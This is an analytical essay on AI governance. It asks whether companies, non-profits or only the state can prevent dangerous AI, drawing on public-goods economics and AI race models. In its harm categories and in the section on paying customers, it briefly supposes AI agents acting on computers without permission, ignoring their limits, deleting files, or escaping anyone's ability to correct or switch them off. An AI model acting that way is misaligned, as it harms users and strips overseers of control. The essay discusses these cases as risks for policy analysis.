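# Can Anyone but the State Protect the Public from Dangerous AI?

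## The argument that only the state can do it

AI governance covers the laws, company policies, technical standards and public institutions through which people try to steer how AI is built and used. People in the field have long disagreed about whether the companies that train the systems, non-profit groups or governments should prevent the worst harms. A common answer is that only a government can do it. In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, gave that answer in a few sentences.

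When the LessWrong post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just asked a US Senate hearing for national and international rules, including revocable licences for sufficiently capable models (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #12*, 2023). The European Union was drafting its own law. The post argued that all of this would backfire, because governments are basically incompetent and elected representatives answer to special interests, so their involvement would make AI more dangerous. It conceded that the environment, public health, infrastructure, the military and financial stability all require enforceable rules, and that a free-for-all would probably be worse than the poor job governments do there. With AI, however, it expected companies to follow the pattern of the Boeing 737 MAX and pass off a new and more dangerous model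 as a slight update of an old one to avoid costly re-certification.

The commenter started from that concession. If rules protect other things that everyone depends on, why not this one? Set out in steps, the reply goes as follows:

1. Stopping dangerous AI is part of protecting the commons.
2. For-profit companies have no incentive to protect the commons.
3. Private non-profit bodies have no power to protect it.
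4. The task therefore falls to the state.
5. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control, does not show that some other body would do better.
6. Anyone who wants to prevent dangerous AI should therefore want a better state, which means either replacing the present one or improving it.

The commenter suspected that most people would prefer to improve government, and conceded that regulation by today's governments might do little or no good against dangerous AI. But the commenter objected that the author had given no reason to expect *less* safety from it, and thought "weak" or "compromised" described government better than "bad".

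### The terms, and the harms in question

A commons, such as city air, is something that many people depend on and that nobody can easily keep others from using or damaging. Public safety from AI is a commons in this sense, because everybody relies on it and a single careless developer could damage it. Economists also speak of public goods, such as the light from a street lamp, which are benefits from which nobody can exclude anyone else and which one person's use does not reduce. The two ideas overlap, but people can damage a commons by using it, as drivers do when they pollute city air.

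Companies might lack the incentive to protect the public because of externalities and free riding. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. A company that releases a risky model creates one, because it collects the revenue while strangers carry part of the risk. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. If a company spends months on testing, rivals who tested nothing get some of the resulting safety. The company therefore has less reason to prevent harm, since it bears only part of the harm and keeps only part of the benefit of preventing it. Not everyone accepts that this settles the matter, and the governance researcher Jade Leung has argued that companies should lead on AI governance.

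Non-profits have the opposite problem, on the commenter's account. They may want safety wholeheartedly, but they cannot order anyone to do anything.

The state can protect the public from dangerous AI. It is the body that makes binding rules for everyone in a territory and may use force to back them up. A driver can't opt out of a speeding fine the way they can cancel a gym membership. The state includes courts, regulators and police as well as the politicians in office. State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its own decisions, and it depends on staff, knowledge, money and legal powers. If a road has no cameras or patrols, the state lacks the capacity to enforce the speed limit there. When the commenter asks for a state "capable of independent judgement and strong, well-considered regulation", they are asking for both capacity and independence from the companies, and a state could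 have plenty of one and little of the other.

"Dangerous AI" needs pinning down too, since people use the phrase for everything from biased hiring software to human extinction. Three kinds of harm matter here:

- **Misuse.** Someone uses an AI system to break into computer networks or to make a biological weapon.
- **Systems acting outside their developers' control.** A system that carries out long tasks on its own takes harmful steps that nobody ordered, perhaps on computers it had no permission to touch.
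- **Loss of human control altogether.** AI systems become powerful enough that nobody can correct them or switch them off. The commenter's "AI-doom/X-risk" refers to this, X-risk being short for existential risk, the extinction or permanent ruin of humanity.

Privacy, bias and lost jobs are serious, but they raise different questions. A state might handle them well and fail completely to prevent the harms above, or the reverse.

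### How much the reply to regulatory capture proves

Step 5 is the most interesting part of the reply. The complaint about capture is that a regulator isn't independent enough of industry. That complaint makes sense only if you trust industry less than government, so it is a strange reason to leave things to industry.

The same exchange happens outside AI. In the comments on Econlib's *Body Snatchers and Regulatory Capture* (2022), a reader cited Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others, and said that a critic of government reform needs to offer a better solution as well as a list of faults. Jon Murphy, another participant, replied that nobody had advocated abandoning government and that the post had nothing to do with anarchy. His answer is fair, and it also puts him fairly close to step 6, since a person can study regulatory capture because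 they want a regulator that resists it.

In a June 2025 commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Peter Salib responded to three critics of proposed AI rules whom he respects, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball. He argued that their criticisms were not exactly wrong but failed to support their conclusion. He thought bills such as New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 1047, both aimed at large-scale AI risk, were better than the average AI bill on the very points that worried these critics. If such bills failed, he expected worse law or no law to follow. His argument is only as strong as that political forecast, but he is surely right that a flawed law should be compared with whatever would actually take its place.

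Applied to the LessWrong exchange, though, that test shows that step 5 answers a claim the post's author never made. The author claimed that the world would be safer with *less government involvement*, not that another guardian should replace the state, so the relevant comparison is between the state and nobody in particular. Capture matters a lot in that comparison, because a friendly regulator gives a company legal force that it would otherwise lack and can use to keep competitors out. Someone can consistently trust companies less than governments and still prefer unregulated companies to companies that control their regulator. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, raised a version of this worry, arguing that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways and probably prove ineffective or counterproductive. On that view,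 Altman's request for licences looks like an early leader trying to keep competitors out, but the request by itself fits the commenter's view just as well, on which a company head is admitting that his industry needs outside restraint.

Another participant in the LessWrong thread asked whether the post had shown that regulation would do harm, rather than just no good: "Did you actually mention a downside vs. no regulation?" The evasion story does not show any harm. A company that disguises a new model as an old one has dodged a rule, but it is no more dangerous than it would have been without the rule, unless the disguise makes the model harder for outsiders to examine. I think the commenter is right on the evidence offered, though other critics have made a better case for harm than the post did.

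### Who is missing from the list

Step 4 works by elimination. It lists three candidates for protecting the public, rules out two, and concludes that only the third, the state, can do it. This conclusion follows only if the list is complete, and the list omits at least two candidates.

One alternative to the state is the industry acting together. Self-regulation means rules that companies set and enforce on themselves, singly or as an industry, and the industry may have an incentive that no single company has. Suppose there are ten AI companies, and a safety measure costs a company 5 but spares each of the ten an expected loss of 2, because an accident at one would wreck public trust in them all. A company acting alone would pay 5 to save itself 2, so it does nothing. If all ten adopt the measure, each pays 5 and saves 20. But a company does better still if only the other nine adopt it, because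 it then saves 18 and pays nothing, instead of gaining a net 15. The group therefore needs some way to hold its members to the deal. The calculation also leaves out losses to anyone other than the companies.

The idea of self-regulation predates 2023. LessWrong's summary of the debate, *Regulation and AI Risk*, lists a 2018 post on self-regulation of safety in AI research and a 2020 post on self-regulation that complies with antitrust law. Antitrust law is a real obstacle because it limits what rivals may agree among themselves.

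The other missing candidate is a private body working under a public licence. In Britain, private garages test cars for roadworthiness each year with the government's authorisation. A garage has no power of its own over motorists, but the law makes its certificate compulsory, and the garage has a reason to be careful because the government can withdraw the authorisation. A licensed private auditor would check AI developers on similar terms. Yampolskiy and Fox came close to this in 2012, according to LessWrong, when they proposed review boards for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They modelled these on the boards that oversee medical and social research at universities. In the United States, federal rules require such boards for much research on human subjects, but the boards are run by the universities, many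 of which are private.

Some of these omissions damage the argument more than others. If companies could reliably police one another, step 4 would be false. Licensed auditors would only make the state's job smaller. The state would still have to set the standard, grant licences and be willing to revoke them, but it would not need to employ everyone who understands the models. A supporter of licensed auditors could therefore accept step 6 with few reservations.

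### Whether the state has the incentive and the power

The commenter asks whether companies have the incentive to protect the public and whether non-profits have the power to, but asks neither question about the state. The reply describes the state as the entity "tasked with" protecting the commons, but an institution can be given a task without having the motive or the means to carry it out.

Tabarrok (2024) argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments neglect harms to future people and foreigners, because neither group has much say in the next election. His examples were public debt and climate change, where governments subsidise fossil fuels and pass over remedies such as a carbon tax. He expected them likewise to accept global, long-term risk from AI for the sake of national, short-term benefit. By contrast, a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Should we nationalize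 AI development* argued that governments are generally more inclined than companies to care about externalities and existential risk, and that the current problem is "ignorance, not indifference".

The difference matters because a government can fix ignorance by hiring people who know the subject, while indifference is much harder to fix. Of the two, only Tabarrok offers evidence, but his examples are slow harms whose victims mostly live later or elsewhere. An AI-assisted attack on a country's hospitals would quickly hurt people who vote there. His argument therefore seems strongest for the gradual loss of human control and weakest for misuse at home.

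On means, the fullest catalogue of what could go wrong comes from the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, who told it as four short stories:

- A safety researcher worries about a new model's unexplored capabilities, but her manager orders her to spend her time on a minor fault in face recognition, because an outdated rule blocks the launch until she fixes it.
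- A regulator refuses computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work inside, while it approves large requests from defence contractors and big AI companies that know how to fill in the forms.
- The United States shuts down its AI companies after a public panic. Researchers move abroad, and within one to four years the danger is back, in countries that care less about safety.
- A licensing law forbids powerful open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the largest companies collect the profits of a monopoly.

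1a3orn presented these as illustrations of patterns, some of them mutually exclusive by design, and they don't show how often such failures would occur. The first is the most troubling for step 4 because it requires no corruption or extreme law, only a rule aimed at the wrong thing and a company with limited safety staff. Regulation can then use up effort that would otherwise have gone into safety, which is the downside the original post lacked.

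Some participants in the LessWrong thread thought that a state could help without being especially competent. One argued that even badly made rules slow AI development down. Another expected the draft European law to do so through compliance costs alone, although it was written to address privacy and bias. A third expected AI regulation to be the usual mixture of annoying rules, useless rules and a few real improvements, but thought that a single improvement could be worth a great deal if it reduced the risk of extinction. On this view, the state needs considerably less capacity, but it still needs some, because delay helps only if it falls on the dangerous work and if developers elsewhere do not use the time to catch up.

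The reply speaks of "the state" in the singular, but a government's power to compel mostly stops at its own border. LessWrong describes several older responses to this problem. McGinnis argued in 2010, partly because of the danger of an arms race, that government should fund research on safe AGI rather than regulate it. Kaushal and Nolan observed in 2015 that restrictions give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them, and proposed public money for projects that meet set criteria. Both proposals still give the state a central role, but funding research takes different abilities from inspecting it. McGinnis also thought that AGI research could go on in a garage, where no regulator would see it. Scherer's view from 2015, that the growing role of large corporations and government bodies makes AI easier to regulate, fits the present better, because training the most capable models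 now takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

A state may also act too late. Goertzel and Pitt suggested in 2012 that governments might not act until a startling achievement made AGI seem possible to the public, and that full AGI might then arrive before negotiators could finish a treaty. The commenter calls for a better state but gives no date for it, and states usually reform slowly.

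## Whether AI risk is a commons problem

The argument for the state starts from the premise that safety from dangerous AI is a commons problem, meaning that people left to themselves will supply too little of it, however much they all want it. This prediction is right for some shared goods but not for others.

### Where safety sits among the kinds of goods

The two properties that define a public good can sort other goods too. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out people who have not paid. The examples in this grid come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

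| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| **Not rival** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) used the example of a pasture open to all, taken from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, to explain how people ruin a common good. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, so Hardin put his gain at nearly +1. The overgrazing hurts everyone who uses the pasture, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Suppose a cow sells for 100 and ruins 300 worth of grass, and 20 herdsmen share the pasture. Each herdsman would gain 100 and lose 15 by adding a cow, so each has reason to add one, even though every cow leaves the group 200 worse off.

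Hardin's general remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", which sounds like a state. He was also open to other arrangements for particular commons. He considered selling overcrowded national parks, or keeping them public and rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue.

A developer that releases a risky model is in the same position as the herdsman, but safety, unlike grass, is not used up. If a country avoids an AI-assisted epidemic, one resident's safety does not reduce another's, and nobody can limit the protection to those who paid for it. Safety therefore belongs in the same part of the grid as a stable climate.

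Hardin's pasture also differs from AI in who gets hurt. Overgrazing mainly hurts the herdsmen, so they can bargain with one another over the size of their herds. Most people whom a dangerous AI system could harm own no AI company and have nothing to offer a developer in return for restraint. A bargain among developers would mainly protect the developers. Someone else has to represent the people outside the bargain, which makes the case for a state stronger for AI than for the pasture.

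### Why people underpay for a good they all want

With bread, each buyer keeps buying until one more loaf is worth to them just what it costs to make. With a public good everyone enjoys the same unit, so the right amount depends on what that unit is worth to all of them together. Paul Samuelson set out the condition in 1954:

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC

Here MRS, the marginal rate of substitution, is how much money (or another private good) a person would give up for one more unit, and MC is the cost of producing that unit. The textbook *Pure and Impure Public Goods* shows that bread is the special case in which everyone except the eater values the loaf at zero.

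Suppose ten hospitals fear the same AI-assisted attacks, and each week of outside testing of a new model costs 100. The first week is worth 50 to each hospital, the second 30, the third 15 and the fourth 8. Together, the ten hospitals value those weeks at 500, 300, 150 and 80, so they should buy three. But no hospital would buy even the first week on its own, because it costs twice what that hospital would gain.

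Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, worked out when one member of a group will pay for a shared good alone. The member will do so if F × V is greater than C, where V is the good's value to the whole group, F is the member's share of that value, and C is the cost. In a large group of equals, F is tiny and nobody pays. Now suppose one of the ten hospitals is big enough to get half of the total gain. The first week is worth 250 to it and the second 150, so it buys both and the other nine pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The third week is worth only 75 to the big hospital, so it stops one week short of what would be best for the group.

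Olson concluded that rational, self-interested members of a large group won't act for their common interest without coercion or some separate reward for those who contribute. This became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to Ostrom, the political scientist who answered Hardin with cases of communities that governed a commons themselves. Olson found an early version of his point in David Hume, who wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, since each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Hume's solution was government, so the commenter's argument is nearly three centuries old. Olson's examples included labour unions, and he thought most of them could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. Bodies other than the state can therefore compel people to contribute, although they may need the law's permission.

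The sociologist Pamela Oliver disputes the claim about size. Larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute, and she thinks that when theory conflicts with empirical research, the theory is usually wrong. Her objection is a strong one for non-rival goods. If another thousand clinics benefit from the testing, the first week of it is still worth 250 to the big hospital, so the hospital still pays for it.

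Billions of people would benefit from safer AI, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and those companies differ greatly in size. On Olson's reasoning, a company with a lot to lose from an accident can be expected to do some safety work voluntarily, but far less than the public would want. Several companies might also gain by sharing the cost of this work, even if everyone else paid nothing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the members of such a subgroup must still bargain with one another, and that the subgroup can't punish free riders by stopping work without hurting itself.

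### Adding up the contributions

In the hospital example, every week of testing counted the same whoever paid for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. Under what he called the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level of the good for everyone, as with a sea wall with one low stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it, as when one laboratory finds a cure.

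The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applied this idea to countries and distinguished five types of global public good. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduced his scheme with examples:

- **Single best effort:** defence against asteroids, which one country can supply for all.
- **Weakest link:** eradicating a disease, or securing nuclear materials.
- **Aggregate effort:** cutting greenhouse gases, where only the total matters.
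- **Mutual restraint:** the non-use of nuclear weapons.
- **Coordination:** common standards for measuring time.

By Barrett's account, enforcement is not normally a problem for a single best effort such as an asteroid defence, which money can buy, although somebody may have to divide the cost. Mutual restraint, such as a ban on nuclear tests, needs no financing, but it depends on getting every country to comply, which is hard to enforce.

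An example with four imaginary AI developers shows how much the type matters. Their levels of care are 9, 7, 6 and 1, and a donor has 3 more units to give them.

| | Total | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | 23 | 9 | 1 |
| Donor gives 3 units to the leader | 26 | 12 | 1 |
| Donor gives 3 units to the laggard | 26 | 9 | 4 |

The donor should back the leader if safety depends on one great discovery, but a gift to the leader achieves nothing if safety depends on nobody releasing a dangerous model. In that second case, 19 of the original 23 units were also wasted, because four developers at level 1 would have been just as safe. The donor does better by helping the laggard, if the laggard wants help. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated may refuse, and a donor cannot force it to accept.

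Weakest-link goods are not always the hardest to provide, though. Theory predicts the least free riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot goods, and the results of the laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) fitted that prediction. A household that skimps on its stretch of sea wall floods itself along with its neighbours, whereas a laboratory that expects a rival to find a cure can save its money. This is encouraging for AI only if every developer values safety enough to do its own share. A developer that doesn't can bring the others down to its own level of safety.

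### Which jobs private actors can do alone

Sorted this way, the work of preventing AI harm falls into quite different types. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and evaluations test them for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Model weights are the numbers a system learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the system.

| Task | How contributions add up | What one private actor can do |
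|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Mostly best shot | Discover a method that everyone can use |
| Published evaluations | Best shot for designing a test, total effort for covering many models | Publish the test and run it on any model it can reach |
| Software patching | Best shot for writing a fix, often weakest link for installing it | Write the fix and give it away |
| Refusing to release a dangerous model | Mutual restraint | Delay the danger until someone else releases a similar model |
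| Securing model weights | Weakest link | Protect its own copy |

AI Impacts likewise classes the technical problems of safety, taken in isolation, as single-best-effort problems. A university or charity with good researchers could solve one without having power over anyone else, so the commenter's complaint that non-profits lack power doesn't apply there. Whether enough people will fund such work voluntarily is a separate question. But a discovery protects nobody until developers use it, and if the safe method makes a model slower or more expensive, some will leave it out. Alignment then has a best-shot stage followed by a weakest-link stage. Software patching is similar when an attacker can enter a whole network through one unpatched machine.

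Refusing to release a model is harder for a company acting alone. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik noted that nobody could enforce such a pause. A company that stopped would let its rivals get ahead and free ride on its caution. Juvshik concluded that regulation is often the only alternative when trust and goodwill are not enough.

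A thief who wants model weights can choose the least guarded copy, just as a thief who wants nuclear material can choose the least guarded store. But this security problem involves only developers whose models are dangerous, since nobody needs to guard a harmless model so closely. As long as very few companies can build a dangerous system, a private agreement among them might be enough. As the cost of building one falls, more companies will have to be included, and an agreement becomes harder to reach and enforce.

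One state can't secure worldwide restraint alone either, because no world government exists to make other states join in. Yet countries have sometimes shown restraint without one. AI Impacts, following Barrett, describes the taboo that has kept every country from using a nuclear weapon since 1945, even when using one might have brought a military advantage. It attributes the taboo partly to a shared understanding of how serious nuclear war would be. Countries agree much less about the danger from AI, so a similar taboo would be harder to build now.

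### Where the public-good label misleads

Blomquist and colleagues think the label is partly right, since free riding may lead markets to supply too little safety. But the label fits safety itself better than the things that produce it. Computing power, research money and skilled people are private goods in the grid's terms, and a company can keep a safety technique secret, at least for a while.

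The paper's first warning is that if everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and countries that create most of the danger may seem less accountable. Of the paper's warnings, this is the most serious for the argument about the state. When one factory poisons a river, people usually make the factory stop or pay rather than ask the whole valley to help pay for clean water. An AI developer that can be identified is more like the factory than like one of a million drivers polluting the air, and "externality" describes its conduct better than "public good" does.

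Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which better tools for understanding how a model works may improve oversight but also help someone build a more powerful and riskier system. Sharing safety research, which the best-shot rule seems to recommend, can therefore do harm. They list work that developers can separate fairly cleanly from capabilities, including testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms, but much alignment research is harder to separate. A donor who supports the leader in the four-developer example may therefore raise both the level of danger and the level of care.

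Companies may also invest less in safety research if they expect to have to give the results away. That would make free riding worse, though by how much depends on the extent to which they do the research to protect themselves.

The paper's historical examples suggest that a government need not wait for the rest of the world before regulating developers on its own territory. Nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed locally or nationally before countries agreed on international standards. In the United States, the Three Mile Island reactor accident led to domestic improvements that later contributed to international rules. However, AI developers may respond to national regulation by moving to places with lighter rules.

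### Three standard remedies

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the research on collective action and AI, and considered three remedies: government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation. In his summary of the review, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) reports that each can help but none is likely to solve every problem. He recommends a mix, and adds that any arrangement will depend on how open developers are about their technology.

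Whether developers must be forced to cooperate depends largely on whether their individual interests conflict with those of the group. Developers that want their systems to work together all gain from a common standard, so they have good reason to agree on one voluntarily. De Neufville finds interests easiest to align when a good is excludable and non-rival, because suppliers can limit its use to those who pay. For example, a firm could sell access to a library of safety tests. But in a race to build the most powerful system, each developer may gain from cutting corners even though all would be safer if none did, and neither a market nor a voluntary agreement removes that incentive.

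Regulation therefore has its clearest advantage in tasks that need restraint from everybody. This is a narrower role than the commenter gave the state. It leaves much research and testing to people who can't compel anyone, though the state might still be the best funder of some of it.

### When the victim is the paying customer

Someone might object that much of the harm from AI falls on the people who buy it. A coding assistant may wipe a firm's database, or a chatbot may give its user bad advice about a medicine. These look like ordinary product defects rather than a commons problem. The customer can complain, switch to a competitor or sue, and the company can charge more for a more reliable version.

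That is a fair description of those cases, but not of misuse. When someone uses an AI system to break into a hospital's network, the product has worked very well for its user, and the harm falls on the hospital, which may never have bought anything from the AI company. As Juvshik points out, AI's dangers reach people who don't use it themselves. But he goes too far when he calls AI itself a public good like a subway. Subways have ticket barriers and AI companies charge for subscriptions, so both can exclude people who don't pay, while it is much harder to keep AI's dangers from reaching people.

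Systems that act outside their developers' control fall somewhere in between. An agent that ignores its limits might delete its owner's files or damage a stranger's server, and the same engineering could prevent both. Customers who pay for reliability then pay for some public safety as well. But they will mostly pay to prevent failures that they can notice and that would cost them money. A buyer can't easily test for a one-in-a-million catastrophe, and would bear only a small part of the damage if it happened. Even where the harm is a product defect, a customer who sues needs a court, which is part of the state, to make the company pay.

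## Whether profit gives companies a reason to protect others

The LessWrong commenter's second premise, that for-profit companies have no incentive to protect the commons, is false if taken literally. A company that caused a disaster would lose customers, staff and perhaps its existence, so it has some reason to avoid one. It is harder to say whether that reason is strong enough when caution costs money.

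Suppose a company can release a new model now or test it for another month. Releasing it now earns the company $6 billion but adds a 0.1% chance of $20 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the early release leaves the world $14 billion worse off on average. But the company is worth only $1 trillion, so even if the courts took everything it had, its own expected loss would be $1 billion. The company comes out $5 billion ahead on average, so it releases the model now.

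This company would wait only if the chance of disaster were above 0.6%. At 0.6%, the expected harm is $120 billion, twenty times what the early release earns. A start-up worth $50 billion with the same opportunity would accept any risk up to 12%, because it has less to lose.

The example is generous to the company because it assumes that courts would trace the harm and make the company pay. It is also a little unfair, because the people who run companies have families and consciences, and some would refuse to take the gamble. The example doesn't explain why one month would be worth $6 billion. Often the reason is that a competitor might otherwise be first.

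### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

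Suppose that there are n teams and that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at:

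s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. A high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting, so teams can afford to be careful. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
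| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More competitors usually mean more danger. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. With many teams, the winner is then probably a strong one that had no need to take risks.

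More surprisingly, a team in a close race is less careful if it knows the race is close. When all the teams know each other's capability, the strongest always wins, but it can only be as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so a team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) will build an AI with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

Skimping on precautions also hurts the teams themselves. The payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each of five bitter rivals who know one another's capabilities an expected payoff of about 0.07, compared with 0.20 if all of them took full precautions.

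The teams in the model need not be companies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations to reduce enmity, and a government laboratory in the same race would have the same reason to neglect safety. The model therefore supports the commenter's doubts about competing companies more than it supports handing the work to competing states. It is also very simple, with one prize, one winner and a single choice of safety level.

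In newer models, companies choose how fast to develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three labs during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all followed a rule on research spending set to maximise their combined payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as an illustration rather than an estimate.

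Gan's common rule is based only on the labs' own interests, not those of customers or the general public. The labs would choose to slow down this much if each could be sure the others would too. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

Gan also separates two reasons for the speed. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, which is an externality, and the labs are competing for a prize. Averaged over the two orders in which one can remove these reasons, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. These shares depend partly on Gan's assumption about the strength of the contest, which was set so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The distinction still matters for policy, because a company that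 had to pay for all the danger it added would still gain by beating the others.

Gan and Armstrong and colleagues seem to disagree about information because they consider different kinds of it. Gan's labs slow to the common pace if they all publish their findings at once, sharing the discoveries that would have put one of them ahead. Armstrong's teams learn only who is ahead. Gan accepts that real companies publish late, keep some results back and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

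In some models, companies can slow down instead of racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed from moment to moment. They are more likely to slow down if the danger is high, if safety research moves quickly and if they care more about the future. At moderate levels of danger, racing and slowing down are both stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with a similar pattern. Two players who always play safe earn 59 each. A player who always plays unsafe against a safe one can earn 121.6, leaving the safe one with 5.4, but may lose everything. When the chance of losing everything is below 51.5%, unsafe play by both is the only stable outcome. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both may settle on safe play or both on unsafe play. The exact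 figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the game, but they show that even a serious risk to the company itself may not be enough to make it act safely.

### Leung's case for the companies

Leung argued the opposite in a 2018 talk, saying that private AI labs should lead the early stages of AI governance. She reasoned that companies build the technology and can see where it is heading, while laws quickly go out of date. Multinational companies also work across borders, which a state mostly cannot. She pointed to companies that make DNA to order, which voluntarily began screening customers' orders for malicious uses a couple of years before screening became US policy.

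Her point about knowledge is strong. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, likewise assume that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise. But they also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. These assumptions are compatible, just as a used-car seller usually knows the most about the car's faults but has a reason to hide them. Her point about global reach is weaker, because a company that operates in many countries still controls only its own models, not its competitors'.

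Leung said that companies care about profit, and that profit can lead them to do what the public wants. She gave several reasons, which vary a lot in strength.

**Fear of bad regulation.** An AI company might behave well so that the government has no reason to impose harsher rules. Companies in other industries have been badly hurt by rules that they failed to shape in time. Leung's examples from biotechnology were export controls and bans on whole types of product. This fear can work as an incentive only if the company believes that the government would otherwise act, so the incentive comes from the state even if the state never has to pass the law. A company may also find it easier to look just responsible enough to put legislators off. Hadfield and Freedman warn in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules in this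 way.

**Public opinion.** Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced a backlash over uses of AI that offended the public or their own staff. Leung said they had responded because they stood to lose customers and employees. Her audience pointed out that after Google engineers protested against selling AI to the government, Google said it would stop but Microsoft said it would carry on. Leung replied that some companies plausibly care a lot about such matters and that others don't, "and they can get away with it". People also can't easily object to a test that a company left out, because they are less likely to hear about it than about a military contract.

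Employees have power over AI companies because skilled researchers are hard to replace. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that California law also voids agreements that would stop them joining a competitor. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the company's non-profit board resigned, but they did so to support the chief executive it had dismissed. Employees can push a company towards safety only if enough of them want that more than they want the company to win. Many own shares in the company, so they gain if it does. Leung was sceptical about how far technical staff could influence a company's strategy.

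**Companies need a functioning world**, with markets, stable politics and living customers. This is the only one of Leung's incentives that grows with the size of the disaster, but it stops growing once the company has lost everything. In the release example, the company releases the model even though a disaster would wipe out its whole value. The labs Gan describes also race even though they would all lose everything in a catastrophe.

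Concern for the world can even make a race more dangerous. According to Trout, industry leaders seem to believe that whoever wins the race to human-level AI will decide the fate of humanity. Someone who believes this and distrusts their competitors has high enmity (e) in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and may cut corners because they think it would be terrible for a rival to win.

Leung's incentives work for frequent faults that customers notice, such as chatbots inventing facts. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, adds that start-ups under pressure to increase revenue quickly find it especially hard to pay for work on rare catastrophes, since that work may never show a benefit. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This suggests the market supplies too little of it, although researchers in most fields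 would probably like more money for safety.

Leung did not think companies could protect the public on their own. She said their incentives can diverge from the public good, they cannot pass laws, and checking compliance often needs an independent organisation. She wanted the private sector to lead governance but be publicly accountable. Companies' behaviour when safety was costly, including their pauses and broken pledges, is better evidence about her case than a list of motives.

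### Sending the company the bill

If a company neglects harm because other people bear it, an obvious remedy is to make the company pay. Tort law lets people sue those who injure them. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it deals directly with the core problem, while other scholars had described it as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil thinks investigators could trace many AI harms to a particular system and its developer.

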